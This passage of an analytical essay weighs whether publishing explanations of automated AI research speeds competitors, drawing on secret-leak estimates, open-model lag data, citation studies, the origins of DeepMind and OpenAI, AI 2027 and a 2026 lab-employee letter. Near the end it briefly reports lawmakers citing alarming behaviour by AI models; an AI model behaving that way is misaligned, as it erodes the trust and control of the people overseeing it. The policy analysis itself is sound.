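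The estimate accounts for limits on what an employee sees. Companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and Buck thinks a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-informed outsider and the chief executive. An employee also learns only one company's secrets, whereas the crystal ball covers all the companies.

The figure of 2.5 months is a weak guide to how fast publication helps competitors. Buck asked what would help make AI go well, and ranked algorithms last partly because most new designs have made little difference to safety, whereas a competitor would probably rank them first. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time and hears a lot of gossip, so the comparison is with an unusually well-informed outsider. A new firm without those contacts would be further behind.

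The number also shouldn't be read as a delay, because Buck compared the value of two bundles of information, not how long each secret lasts. Suppose a company has ten secrets, and nine of them come out within a month while the tenth lasts two years. A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead would reveal only the nine, but it might still be worth as much as the job because it would also reveal other companies' news. The estimate is therefore compatible with a few secrets lasting much longer than 2.5 months, and publishing those would make the most difference.

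Some of Buck's own examples are of things OpenAI knew well before the public did. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck also believes OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that simply giving models more practice at long tasks would not produce enormous gains.

The Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training data. Google DeepMind published them in 2022, but according to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them. So q was close to zero for those two companies, at least for the main result, and the paper could have helped only developers who were further behind.

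The second case was the opposite. OpenAI was secretive about one of the most important methods of the period, the one behind o1, which used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step before answering. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it. This is hearsay from a source Buck doesn't name. If it is true, people at the leading company put q near zero for their closest rivals when it was much higher, even though they were better placed than almost anyone to know what those rivals were doing.

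### How long copying takes

Another way to estimate h is to see how soon others match a result after a company releases it. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it about four months later, in January 2025, with R1, a reasoning model with open weights that anyone can download for free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came 130 days after the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score, counting from o1's release.

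But OpenAI had been working on the method since at least November 2023, when rumours called it Q*. The gap was about 14 months counting from then. No public model reached R1's level by Raschka's measure in the first ten of those months, but an open model did within about four months of o1's release. Seeing o1 work may have persuaded DeepSeek that the approach was worth the cost, much as Bostrom argued that a demonstration makes others more likely to succeed. DeepSeek may equally have been well on the way already, and one case isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

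Raschka counts the days from when a closed model first reached a given score on an index of standard tests to when an open-weight model with the same score came out. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind. The current open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

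Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index; an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on hacking tasks at six to seven months.

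The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on the public sets, but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to the true lag.

The direction of the count also matters. The research firm SemiAnalysis starts from a closed model and waits for an open one to match it. On its combination of four tests, no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Raschka, counting back from the open model, puts Llama only 71 days behind. The two use different tests, but counting back also leaves out the months when open developers had nothing new to release. The relevant figure for h is the wait after the closed model's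 release. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

If we take four months as the average wait and assume a constant rate again, ρ is 3 a year, about twenty times the rate for BUSBY's secret flaws. A company that lacked a method would have a 22 percent chance of reaching it within a month and a 95 percent chance within a year. The difference from software flaws is plausible because AI developers all want roughly the same improvements and can see from a released model what is achievable, while a flaw hunter searches through millions of lines of code without knowing whether they contain a flaw.

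The lag could overestimate or underestimate h, because developers can match a score without learning the method behind it. Buck notes that open-weight developers usually have less compute and worse data, so they may know a method for months before they can use it well, which would make the lag too long. But they also train their models on the output of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, which raises scores without revealing how the stronger model was made. For this reason, Buck thinks their algorithms are further behind than their scores. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A secret could therefore be many months old before the measured lag begins.

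Information took longer to leak in a 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and they knew the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. Plans took at least as long to leak as technical details, so even a general statement of what a company is doing may be new to its competitors.

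Mansfield did not study AI companies, and information probably travels faster now than it did four decades ago. But his study concerns knowledge of plans and methods, which a test score does not reveal, and the measures that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment are that kind of knowledge. Waiting four months may be about right for information about what a released model can do, but a year is a more cautious guess for information about how the company made it.

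### If the best models stay inside

All the recent copying times come from a period when companies released their best models fairly soon. Buck thinks competition forced them to, because a company that holds back a strong model can lose customers to a rival that releases one. In the near term, this competition may shrink the insiders' advantage further. But a company whose AI speeds up its own research might get far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals, and could then keep its best model for internal use.

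That would remove several ways for others to catch up. Competitors could not test the model to see what had become possible, train on its output, or use it for their own research. Buck suggests that gossip might also decrease if the company became more careful about what its staff said. Even a company that kept releasing products might reveal less, because users learn less about the underlying model from a finished application than from direct access.

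Some information would still get out. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, although it had no plans at the time to release it. California's law SB 53 requires companies to report every three months to a state office on the risks of models they use internally. Neither disclosure gives competitors the model's output, and the reports to the state may never reach them. Buck expects the leading company to become less transparent overall, though public pressure after a serious accident could force more openness.

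Publishing a method speeds up other companies more if they would otherwise have taken longer to find it. If a method would make a company's research 5 percent faster, getting it four months earlier saves about 6 days, and getting it a year earlier saves about 18. The larger figure holds only if no better method replaces this one within the year, and a replacement is more likely if AI research is accelerating.

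## Whether explaining known facts changes what people work on

Nobody has measured how much publicizing already known facts, which Bostrom called an attention hazard, affects automated AI research. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether publicity for scientific papers changes what specialists cite and write, even though they could already read those papers.

### A newspaper strike

The sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues studied whether coverage in the New York Times affected how often papers in the New England Journal of Medicine were cited. Medical researchers could read these papers whether or not a newspaper mentioned them. The study compared papers from 1979 that the Times had covered with uncovered papers in the same category and issue of the journal. According to a press release from Phillips's university, UCSD (1991), the covered papers received 73 percent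 more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

Times journalists may have picked the better papers, a possibility Phillips could test because of a strike. From August to November 1978, the newspaper produced a reduced "edition of record" but sold no copies, so its journalists still chose papers to cover but the public never saw their choices. Phillips found no citation advantage for the papers chosen during the strike, although there should have been one if the journalists' selection explained the gap.

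This evidence is too weak to disprove the other explanation, although the press release treats it as disproof. Three months of a weekly journal is about 13 issues, and the Times covered only some of the papers in them. A real advantage could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Journalists may also have chosen studies differently for a shortened newspaper that nobody could buy.

The result also combines researchers who gave more weight to findings they already knew with researchers who learned of them from the Times. Phillips suggested that regular readers of the journal came across the findings twice, while other researchers looked up a paper only because they had seen it in the Times. Other newspapers and broadcasters also followed the Times in choosing stories, so the 73 percent may reflect their coverage too.

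### New encyclopedia articles on old chemistry

For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran a randomised experiment with facts that were already in textbooks. They paid PhD students $100 an article to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, mostly from graduate courses. They uploaded a random half, nearly all in January 2015, and held back the rest.

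Scientists rarely cite encyclopedias even when they use them, so Thompson and Hanley looked at wording instead of citations. They scored how closely the vocabulary of each encyclopedia article matched that of chemistry papers in Elsevier journals. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with those published three to nine months after it.

The average similarity score started at about 1.48 percent. It fell by 0.026 percentage points for the articles held back as a control group, as chemists moved on to other subjects, and rose by about 0.007 points for the uploaded articles. The difference of 0.033 points is about 2 percent of the starting level, and more than three quarters of it comes from the fall in the control group. The comparison is still fair because topics were assigned to the groups at random. But each group had only about 21 topics, so a few that happened to go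 out of fashion could have affected the result. The reported standard error of 0.010 is meant to allow for this, though standard errors are less reliable with so few topics.

Thompson and Hanley estimate that each new article influenced about 250 scientific papers, though the influence on a paper may be no more than a few changed words. The clearest change was in the 4 percent of papers most similar to the article, where the number of papers rose by about 7 percent, or 41 papers in Elsevier's journals. Elsevier has about 16 percent of the market, so they scale up from 41 to estimate the total across all publishers.

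The effect was largest in the introductions of papers, where authors explain how their work fits into the field. It was less than half as large in the methods sections, at 0.012 points with a standard error of 0.009, which is compatible with no effect. The methods sections matter more for the pace of research because they describe what chemists did. However, many of the experiments in those papers probably began before the upload, so a longer study might have found a larger effect.

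The new articles contained 107 academic references in total, so the experiment also tested whether a mention on Wikipedia brings a paper more citations. In two statistical models, papers cited in the uploaded articles had 91 percent more citations than those in the control articles. A third model used the logarithm of the citation count, which gives less weight to a few very popular papers. It estimated a gain of about 24 percent, with an error too large to rule out zero. The models as reported do not adjust for each paper's earlier citations. A positive effect is plausible, but the 91 percent figure is unreliable.

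The uploaded pages drew more than 4,400 views a month each. That count includes other readers of existing pages, because Wikipedia's editors had moved some of the new text into them. A second round with 45 articles on econometrics drew less than a thirtieth as many views, too few to test for any effect. Thompson and Hanley found the largest effect among authors in the richest fifth of countries and none they could detect in the poorest two fifths. They think this is most likely because scientists in poorer countries use Wikipedia less. Another possible reason is that an encyclopedia article is most useful to someone who can then get hold of the journals.

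### Posts on Twitter

At least five randomised trials have tested whether promoting a paper on Twitter (now X) increases its citations. The most careful is reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024). Eleven scientists, with about 15,000 followers each on average, tweeted about one randomly chosen paper a month from a journal in their field until each had covered ten. For each tweeted paper, four others from the same journal and month served as controls.

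On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the paper 3.9 times as often as the controls, and the next day 2.6 times as often. Three years later it had 7 percent more citations than the controls in one database and 12 percent more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues concluded that tweeting probably doesn't raise citations, and that social media attention seems to have little effect on the scientific literature.

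Their data don't support so firm a conclusion. By their own calculation, they would have needed three to seven times as many tweeted papers to detect effects of 7 to 12 percent. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a tenth to a rise of about a third, based on a rough calculation from the p-values. Each tweet also led only 18 people on average to click through to the paper.

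Branch and colleagues also review the earlier trials. In the first, a public health journal posted about its papers on a blog, Facebook and Twitter at three different times after publication. *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) describes this trial further.

| Field | Promotion | Citations compared with controls | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health, 130 papers | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13 percent more after two years (4.11 against 3.65) | Very few followers; difference not significant |
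| Cardiology, 694 papers | Twitter, with a day of free access to the paper | 12 percent more | Not significant in a later reanalysis |
| Heart and chest surgery | Tweets from 13 accounts | Gain of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year | An outside reanalysis found no benefit |
| Headache medicine, 48 papers | A campaign with press releases, graphics, videos and social media | 11 to 19 percent more after two years | Small; significant in only two of three databases |
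| Ecology and wildlife, 550 papers | One tweet by a well-known scientist | 7 to 12 percent more after three years | Not significant; too few papers |

Some trials found a significant difference and others did not, but four of the five have similar estimates, between 7 and 19 percent. The exception is the surgery trial, whose researchers stand by their result. A true effect of about 10 percent would explain why only some trials found a significant difference. That effect is uncertain because the day of free access may have raised citations in the cardiology trial, and researchers may be less likely to publish a trial that finds nothing.

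Machine-learning researchers seem more responsive, although the evidence is weaker. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) studied thousands of papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They matched each paper with another on a similar topic, from the same year and the same conference or journal, whose authors had similar standing. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches, and papers that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, against 12.

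The two account holders chose papers they thought people would find exciting, rather than choosing at random, and they may be good at predicting this. Weissburg and colleagues checked that conference referees had given similar scores to the papers and their matches, but they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. They also tried to adjust for hidden differences by assuming that anything that makes a paper popular affects its review score and its citations equally. But a new tool from a famous company might get ordinary reviews and still attract thousands of users, and the matching did not account for where the authors worked. The adjustment for hidden differences reduced the estimated effect, but it stayed above zero.

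AK and Komatsuzaki shared half of these papers within a day of release, at a time when the major conferences were accepting thousands of papers a year. Many readers must have learned of a paper from the tweet, so this effect too comes largely from people learning that a paper exists. Most people in the field already know about automated AI research, so another article about it should change less than the first mention of an obscure paper.

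### Citations and progress

An author can cite a paper without having done anything differently because of it. If authors include about the same number of references whatever they read, publicity for one paper takes citations away from others without speeding up research.

Suppose publicity raises citations of a topic by 10 percent, and one in ten of the extra citations comes from a team that changed its project. Work on the topic then rises by about 1 percent. If half of those teams would otherwise have done equally useful AI research, the additional effort that belongs in the attention formula is only about half a percent. Both fractions are guesses, but they show that research effort can rise much less than citations do.

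Companies may also react differently from scientists. An academic who reads about a topic can easily add a sentence to a paper's introduction, but a research director who takes up automated AI research has to move staff and chips from other work, which makes a response less likely. When a director does respond, though, the decision can involve hundreds of people, and it would not appear in citation counts.

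Two studies of patents come closer to measuring the pace of invention, although they concern technical details that were not yet public. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not publish their work or apply for patents abroad, and the government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view and that fewer later inventions built on it. Firms that had received orders also moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960.

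Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied the opposite change, a 1999 US law that required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. The law brought publication forward by about two years. The economists compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the law did not affect the European ones. After the change, later patents cited the US ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents became less alike, while patents in related but more distant areas became more alike. Inventors seem to have stopped duplicating their closest competitors' work and borrowed more from inventors in more distant areas.

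Patent citations are an imperfect measure too, partly because examiners add many of them. Still, both studies found that access to technical details changed what people invented, whereas Thompson and Hanley found little sign that explaining textbook chemistry changed what chemists did in the laboratory. The comparison is loose, since the studies cover different fields and use different measures, but it fits the view that new methods affect the pace of research more than reminders of known facts do.

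### Whether warnings about AI helped to start the race

The best-known claim that public explanation accelerated AI concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that an AI much smarter than people would probably be a catastrophe. On February 3, 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet, took it as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism of Altman's company. If so, Altman had a reason to exaggerate, though he may still have been sincere.

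The part about DeepMind has some support. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to America in 2010 to look for money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. There Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who invested in the company. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in the introduction to Thiel.

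An introduction to an investor is a personal favour rather than a publication, but Yudkowsky's writing had helped create the circle of people who went to such conferences, so it may have contributed indirectly. His writing probably did not give Legg the idea, because Legg had already done academic work on machine intelligence and helped popularise the term AGI.

LessWrong's *Book review* reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more, because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. If he was right that it had become mainstream, sympathetic investors were hard to find for only about two years. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, although Facebook had offered more.

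How much time the introduction saved depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody knows. If DeepMind would have started a year later, and it accounted for a tenth of the field's pace, the introduction saved the field about 37 days. If the founders would have found another investor within three months, it saved about nine days. It saved more if DeepMind's early results also persuaded other companies to start sooner.

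OpenAI's founding in 2015 is harder to attribute. Altman was there, so the claim that Yudkowsky mattered to the decision deserves some weight. But Mallaby's history, as the LessWrong review describes it, gives other reasons. Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and resented losing it to Google. He feared that a large corporation would control AI, and had reacted strongly when Google's co-founder Larry Page called it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing people. Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, had also heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, and Hassabis felt that they then used them to set up a competitor.

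Musk presented both the attempted purchase and OpenAI as ways to make AI safer. Without concern about AI risk, the founders would have needed another reason to start a nonprofit laboratory. But DeepMind's plans came from a private meeting, and personal rivalry seems to have mattered too, so public writing about risk was at most one cause among several.

Commercial returns might have drawn much the same people to AI even if nobody had warned about it. Google started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed warnings of catastrophe. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Neither man needed Yudkowsky to interest him in AI. These examples only partly support this explanation, because neither group had set out to build AGI as openly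 as DeepMind and OpenAI had. OpenAI also trained the large language models that made AI a mass product, and another company might have taken longer to try.

Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because much of the history suggests that Altman and Musk started it for reasons unrelated to competition from China. If Mallaby is right and several companies would have started racing at about the same time anyway, an early warning that brought in one more founder did little to change when the race began.

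In the same history, a smaller piece of information had a quicker effect. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Companies had been fairly cautious about releasing models until then, but once ChatGPT became popular, they all had much more to lose by being cautious. If this account is right, a false rumour about a rival's progress changed a company's plans within weeks, even though it contained no method. That supports the concern that measurements of how far ahead a competitor is can speed others up, although in this case ChatGPT's success did far more than the rumour to change the industry.

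### AI 2027

The most widely read public explanation of automated AI research is probably *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 and set in the near future. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research until people can no longer keep up. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and one in which they slow down. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

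Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the story. Another 166,000 had watched an interview with two of its members. The group also spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative host Glenn Beck. Interest continued into August 2026, when the AI safety podcast AXRP devoted an episode to the story, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), although the group had by then moved on to a new project, *AI 2040*.

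A forecast like *AI 2027* could help bring about what it describes. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues deny in a footnote that they wanted this, writing that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass." There is no reason to doubt them, but readers may still react in ways they did not intend. In the story, the fictional company OpenBrain is worth trillions of dollars by October 2027. An investor who finds the growth believable and the danger exaggerated could read this as a reason to buy shares in real AI companies.

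We found no good evidence that the story led anyone to invest in AI companies. Investors were already keen to fund them. One critic thought AI companies would have to release products to keep their funding. The AI Futures Project replied that Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion without a product. If investors would pay that much for a company openly aiming to build superintelligence, most of them had little to learn from a story about superintelligence.

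The clearest sign that AI 2027 reached politicians is that JD Vance, the US vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. That is unusual for speculative writing, but his remark doesn't show that he acted on what he read. A politician could take from AI 2027 either a reason to slow AI companies down or a reason to help them beat China.

The group gave a talk at OpenAI in the spring of 2025, and that October Altman announced a target date for an automated AI researcher. This order of events is consistent with the story having influenced the company, but it fits at least as well with the company having influenced the story, since Kokotajlo had worked there and the story drew on what people inside the industry expected. The story and the target may also have had a common cause, because AI systems were rapidly getting better at writing code, which made the forecast more believable and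 the target more realistic.

An effect might also show up in people's decisions to start companies. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. They had already spent years at Google using AI to lay out chips, so they hardly needed a public explanation to give them the idea. But investors with no experience in AI research might well rely on newspapers and podcasts to decide which ideas to back, so public writing could make it easier for specialists to raise money for something they already wanted to do.

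### What the anecdotes can support

Altman's tweet is good evidence that at least some of OpenAI's founders were thinking about ideas of AI risk, but much weaker evidence that these ideas made AI arrive sooner. Phillips could compare the Times's choices in ordinary months with its choices during a strike, but nobody can observe what would have happened in 2015 if Yudkowsky had written nothing.

These stories also come from an unusual group, since Altman and the founders of DeepMind became famous by building something. Others read the same warnings and decided to work on safety, campaign for regulation or stay out of AI, and nobody asks them about the companies they might have started. If the warnings drew in ten founders and kept away ten equally able ones, the net effect on the pace of AI research could be zero, even if the ten who joined all truthfully said the warnings had inspired them.

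A useful survey would ask founders, research directors and investors what they were planning before they came across a particular publication and what they changed afterwards. It would have to include people who changed nothing or moved away from AI research. Researchers could also use funding records to compare investment in automated AI research with investment in other uses of AI before and after a widely read article. But a new model released in the same month could affect both the article and the investment.

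The historical cases suggest that drawing attention to a subject is most likely to matter among people who are not yet interested in it. In 2010 very few investors took AGI seriously, so getting one more interested may have helped a company get started. Today another plain account of automated AI research should have almost no effect at a leading company, though it could still matter to a wealthy investor or a government that has not yet noticed the subject.

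## The argument that insiders already know, and where it fails

People who explain automated AI research to the public often say they can't be speeding it up, because insiders already know everything in the explanation. This argument assumes that everyone able to automate AI research already knows what the explanation says, and that anyone who doesn't know it can't act on it. If both assumptions are true, then q or r is zero for every group in the formula for days saved through knowledge, and the publication saves no days.

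A publication can increase effort on automated AI research by drawing attention to it, even if it contains nothing new. The argument that insiders already know therefore also depends on a premise its defenders rarely state, which is that people who know about automated AI research already give it as much weight as they ever will.

### Who makes the argument

One of the clearest examples is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020). Jones argued that large companies could already build far more powerful AI than anybody had built, but hadn't because they didn't realise it was possible. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's new text model, had cost about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. Jones feared that GPT-3 would lead such companies to start projects 100 times larger within months.

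A forum moderator worried that the post might encourage those projects but recommended it to readers anyway. The moderator reasoned that many machine-learning researchers already held this view, that the next post on the subject would probably say less about safety, and that the post had spread so far that "in some sense the cat is out of the bag." The moderator was claiming that one more recommendation would make little difference, which is weaker than claiming it would make none.

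In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) draws on experience in AI safety research to defend openness. Colleagues often told Beren about ideas they considered too dangerous to share that turned out to have been published years earlier, with mixed results. Beren compares research on making AI more capable to an efficient market, in which so many people are looking for improvements that an outsider's idea is rarely new. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns ideas people thought up themselves, so it is weak evidence about facts that come from inside a leading company.

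The researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in part. He wrote that an unknown person who names the next big advance in AI probably does no harm, even if the person is right, because "random people make claims like that all the time and nobody listens." But that might not hold if the speaker is a prominent researcher, controls funding, publishes code that works immediately, or is unusually good at explaining things. Writers who explain automated AI research well belong to the last group, so Byrnes's point applies less to them.

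### Followers who can act on what they read

Even if the most capable organisations already know a result, publishing it may change somebody else's plans. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable actors. A government may employ researchers who could work out a result for themselves, but many smaller groups could not. Gregory Lewis makes a similar argument, which the charity incubator Nonlinear includes in its digest of writing on dangerous information. He points out that "a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind" and may learn from a publication something an expert would find obvious.

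AI research has followers too. Clark lists two new firms that want to automate it: Mirendil, and Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million in May 2026. A third start-up, Intology, shows how far a follower can get with another company's model. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes its results on PostTrainBench, which gives an AI system ten hours on a single chip to improve small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent without special software and 44.7 percent with Intology's, which makes a language model a more capable researcher. On a version of the test with more than 4,000 chip-hours, Intology's system beat the human baseline. If we assume a chip rents for $3 an hour, that much computing costs about $12,000.

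The premise that outsiders can't act is therefore false for research on small models. A defender of the argument can reply that the models in this test are tiny, that training a frontier model costs far more, and that followers have little influence on when the frontier moves. Firms like Ricursive Intelligence, which was started by chip designers, are also often founded by specialists who had the idea long before reading about it in a newspaper.

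The argument that insiders already know is a good one if a publication only describes the idea of automated AI research, but it is weaker if the publication explains a method. Intology gained ten points by changing how it used the model, not the model itself, and a detailed article could teach another small firm to do the same.

### Rivals who do not know

Insiders don't all know the same things, because the leading companies keep secrets from one another. An employee who says "everyone knows this" may mean everyone at the same company. For example, OpenAI reportedly assumed, wrongly, that its rivals already knew the method behind its first reasoning model.

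The more people share a secret, the sooner it is likely to leak. The AI safety company Conjecture calculated this risk when it wrote its policy on dangerous information. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it drops to 21 percent. A leading AI company has far more than 30 researchers, so on this reasoning its rivals should hear about most of its secrets.

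The calculation assumes that people keep or leak the secret independently of one another, and it leaves out how long the secret has to last. Companies can also divide information so that few people know all of it. One essay in Nonlinear's digest opposes secrecy but accepts that Apple keeps some secrets for two or three years. A leak to one person at one rival may also be too vague to use.

A better reply is that outside writers will seldom be the first to tell a rival anything if they only repeat gossip. A journalist who has learned about a company's method must have heard it from somebody, and that person may well talk to people at rival companies too. But this reply doesn't cover the company's own staff, or evaluators such as METR that the company allows to see its private data. They can't infer from what they or their colleagues know that a rival knows it too.

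### Knowing something without making it a priority

In the discussion of Jones's post, a reader asked why Google had not already trained a much larger model in private, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 used. The writer Gwern replied that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and the skill but lacked "the courage of their convictions." Gwern wrote that, unlike OpenAI, they did not believe simple models would become powerful if they were large enough.

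Another reader worried that Gwern's comment amounted to a persuasive essay urging OpenAI's rivals to compete with it. Jones answered that executives could easily ask why a competitor had something they lacked. A third reader thought that having an idea was weak evidence that a company would change its plans. Anyone in the car industry could have said at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet the established makers were still slow to switch.

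Conjecture's rules accounted for this possibility. Its staff could not tell outsiders that the company was even interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique. Nonlinear's digest gives another example. For a long time anybody could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but a wave of poisonings began only after publicity about the method.

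Companies act more slowly than a lone poisoner, and events after 2020 suggest that this makes a large difference. Jones's post spread well beyond LessWrong, and the technology site Slashdot carried its opening. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times the size of GPT-3. Jones wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears" and that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than expected.

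The companies did eventually change course. About two years after GPT-3, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved enormously towards larger models, and suggested that the steady run of results since GPT-3 had persuaded them. DeepMind seems to have begun work on its own large model, Gopher, fairly soon after GPT-3. So the outsiders who discussed DeepMind's lack of conviction in 2020 may already have been slightly out of date, and OpenAI's results probably did much more than commentary to change minds.

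For automated AI research, the equivalent of GPT-3 would be a success with measured results. METR's figure of "about twice as fast" is more likely to persuade a hesitant company than an essay arguing that the company should be interested.

### Scattered facts in one place

Readers who already have access to every fact in an article can still learn something from seeing them together. In the essay where he gave a 60 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, Clark combined public test results into what he called a mosaic. He wrote that every test has flaws, but that the overall trend matters more than any single score.

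| Test | What the AI system has to do | Best score at launch | Best score in Clark's essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% |

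Someone who had seen only one of these rows could have blamed the rise on a badly designed test, but it is harder to explain all three that way. Readers also learned that a co-founder of Anthropic found the public evidence convincing, which they could not have learned from the scores.

But the companies most able to automate AI research run these tests on their own models, so they hardly need a list of the results. The list also doesn't tell anyone how to improve a score. AI systems can now search and summarise the literature in minutes, so a company that wants such a list can have one made. Clark's essay probably did more to persuade people who don't follow AI tests than to help those who do.

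Assembling methods is a more serious concern. Beren notes that researchers rarely publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature is often an idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Published successes are unreliable too, because many work only on small models. A company may therefore have read about every useful technique without knowing which ones work.

Suppose the literature contains 100 techniques for organising research agents, five of which work at scale. At $200,000 per technique, testing all 100 costs $20 million. If someone with experience publishes a list of the ten best candidates, and it includes all five, the cost falls to $2 million. Every technique on the list was already public, so the saving comes entirely from the selection.

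### Knowing that others know

Some decisions depend on what other people believe. Suppose a start-up needs $500 million and five investors could each provide $100 million. All five privately think automated AI research will work, but each expects the other four to dismiss it, so none invests. A widely read article could change this without telling them anything new about AI, because each would know the others had read it too.

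The moderator who defended Jones's post recommended it partly because a good account of the arguments could create "common knowledge", which would help people coordinate. This doesn't fit well with the claim that publishing adds nothing. If an article can help cautious people coordinate, it can also help investors who want to go faster.

Investors may no longer need an article to give them confidence in one another. Recursive Superintelligence had already raised its $500 million, and Clark estimates that organisations aiming to automate AI research are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. We know of no investment that depended on an article giving investors this confidence.

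There is better evidence that public statements affect how companies and governments deal with one another. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which said that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text in Clark's newsletter. The passage on competition, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. More than 1,200 people signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

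Few people at these companies were probably surprised to read that automation might be close, but they could not easily have known beforehand how many of their counterparts at rival firms would say so in public.

In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to "pace the frontier". The wording suggests that the lawmakers had seen the statement, but the reason they gave for writing was alarming behaviour by AI models. Federal officials had begun to act before the statement appeared. According to Fortune (2026), export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another. The statement may have made coordination easier to discuss, but governments did not wait for it before acting.

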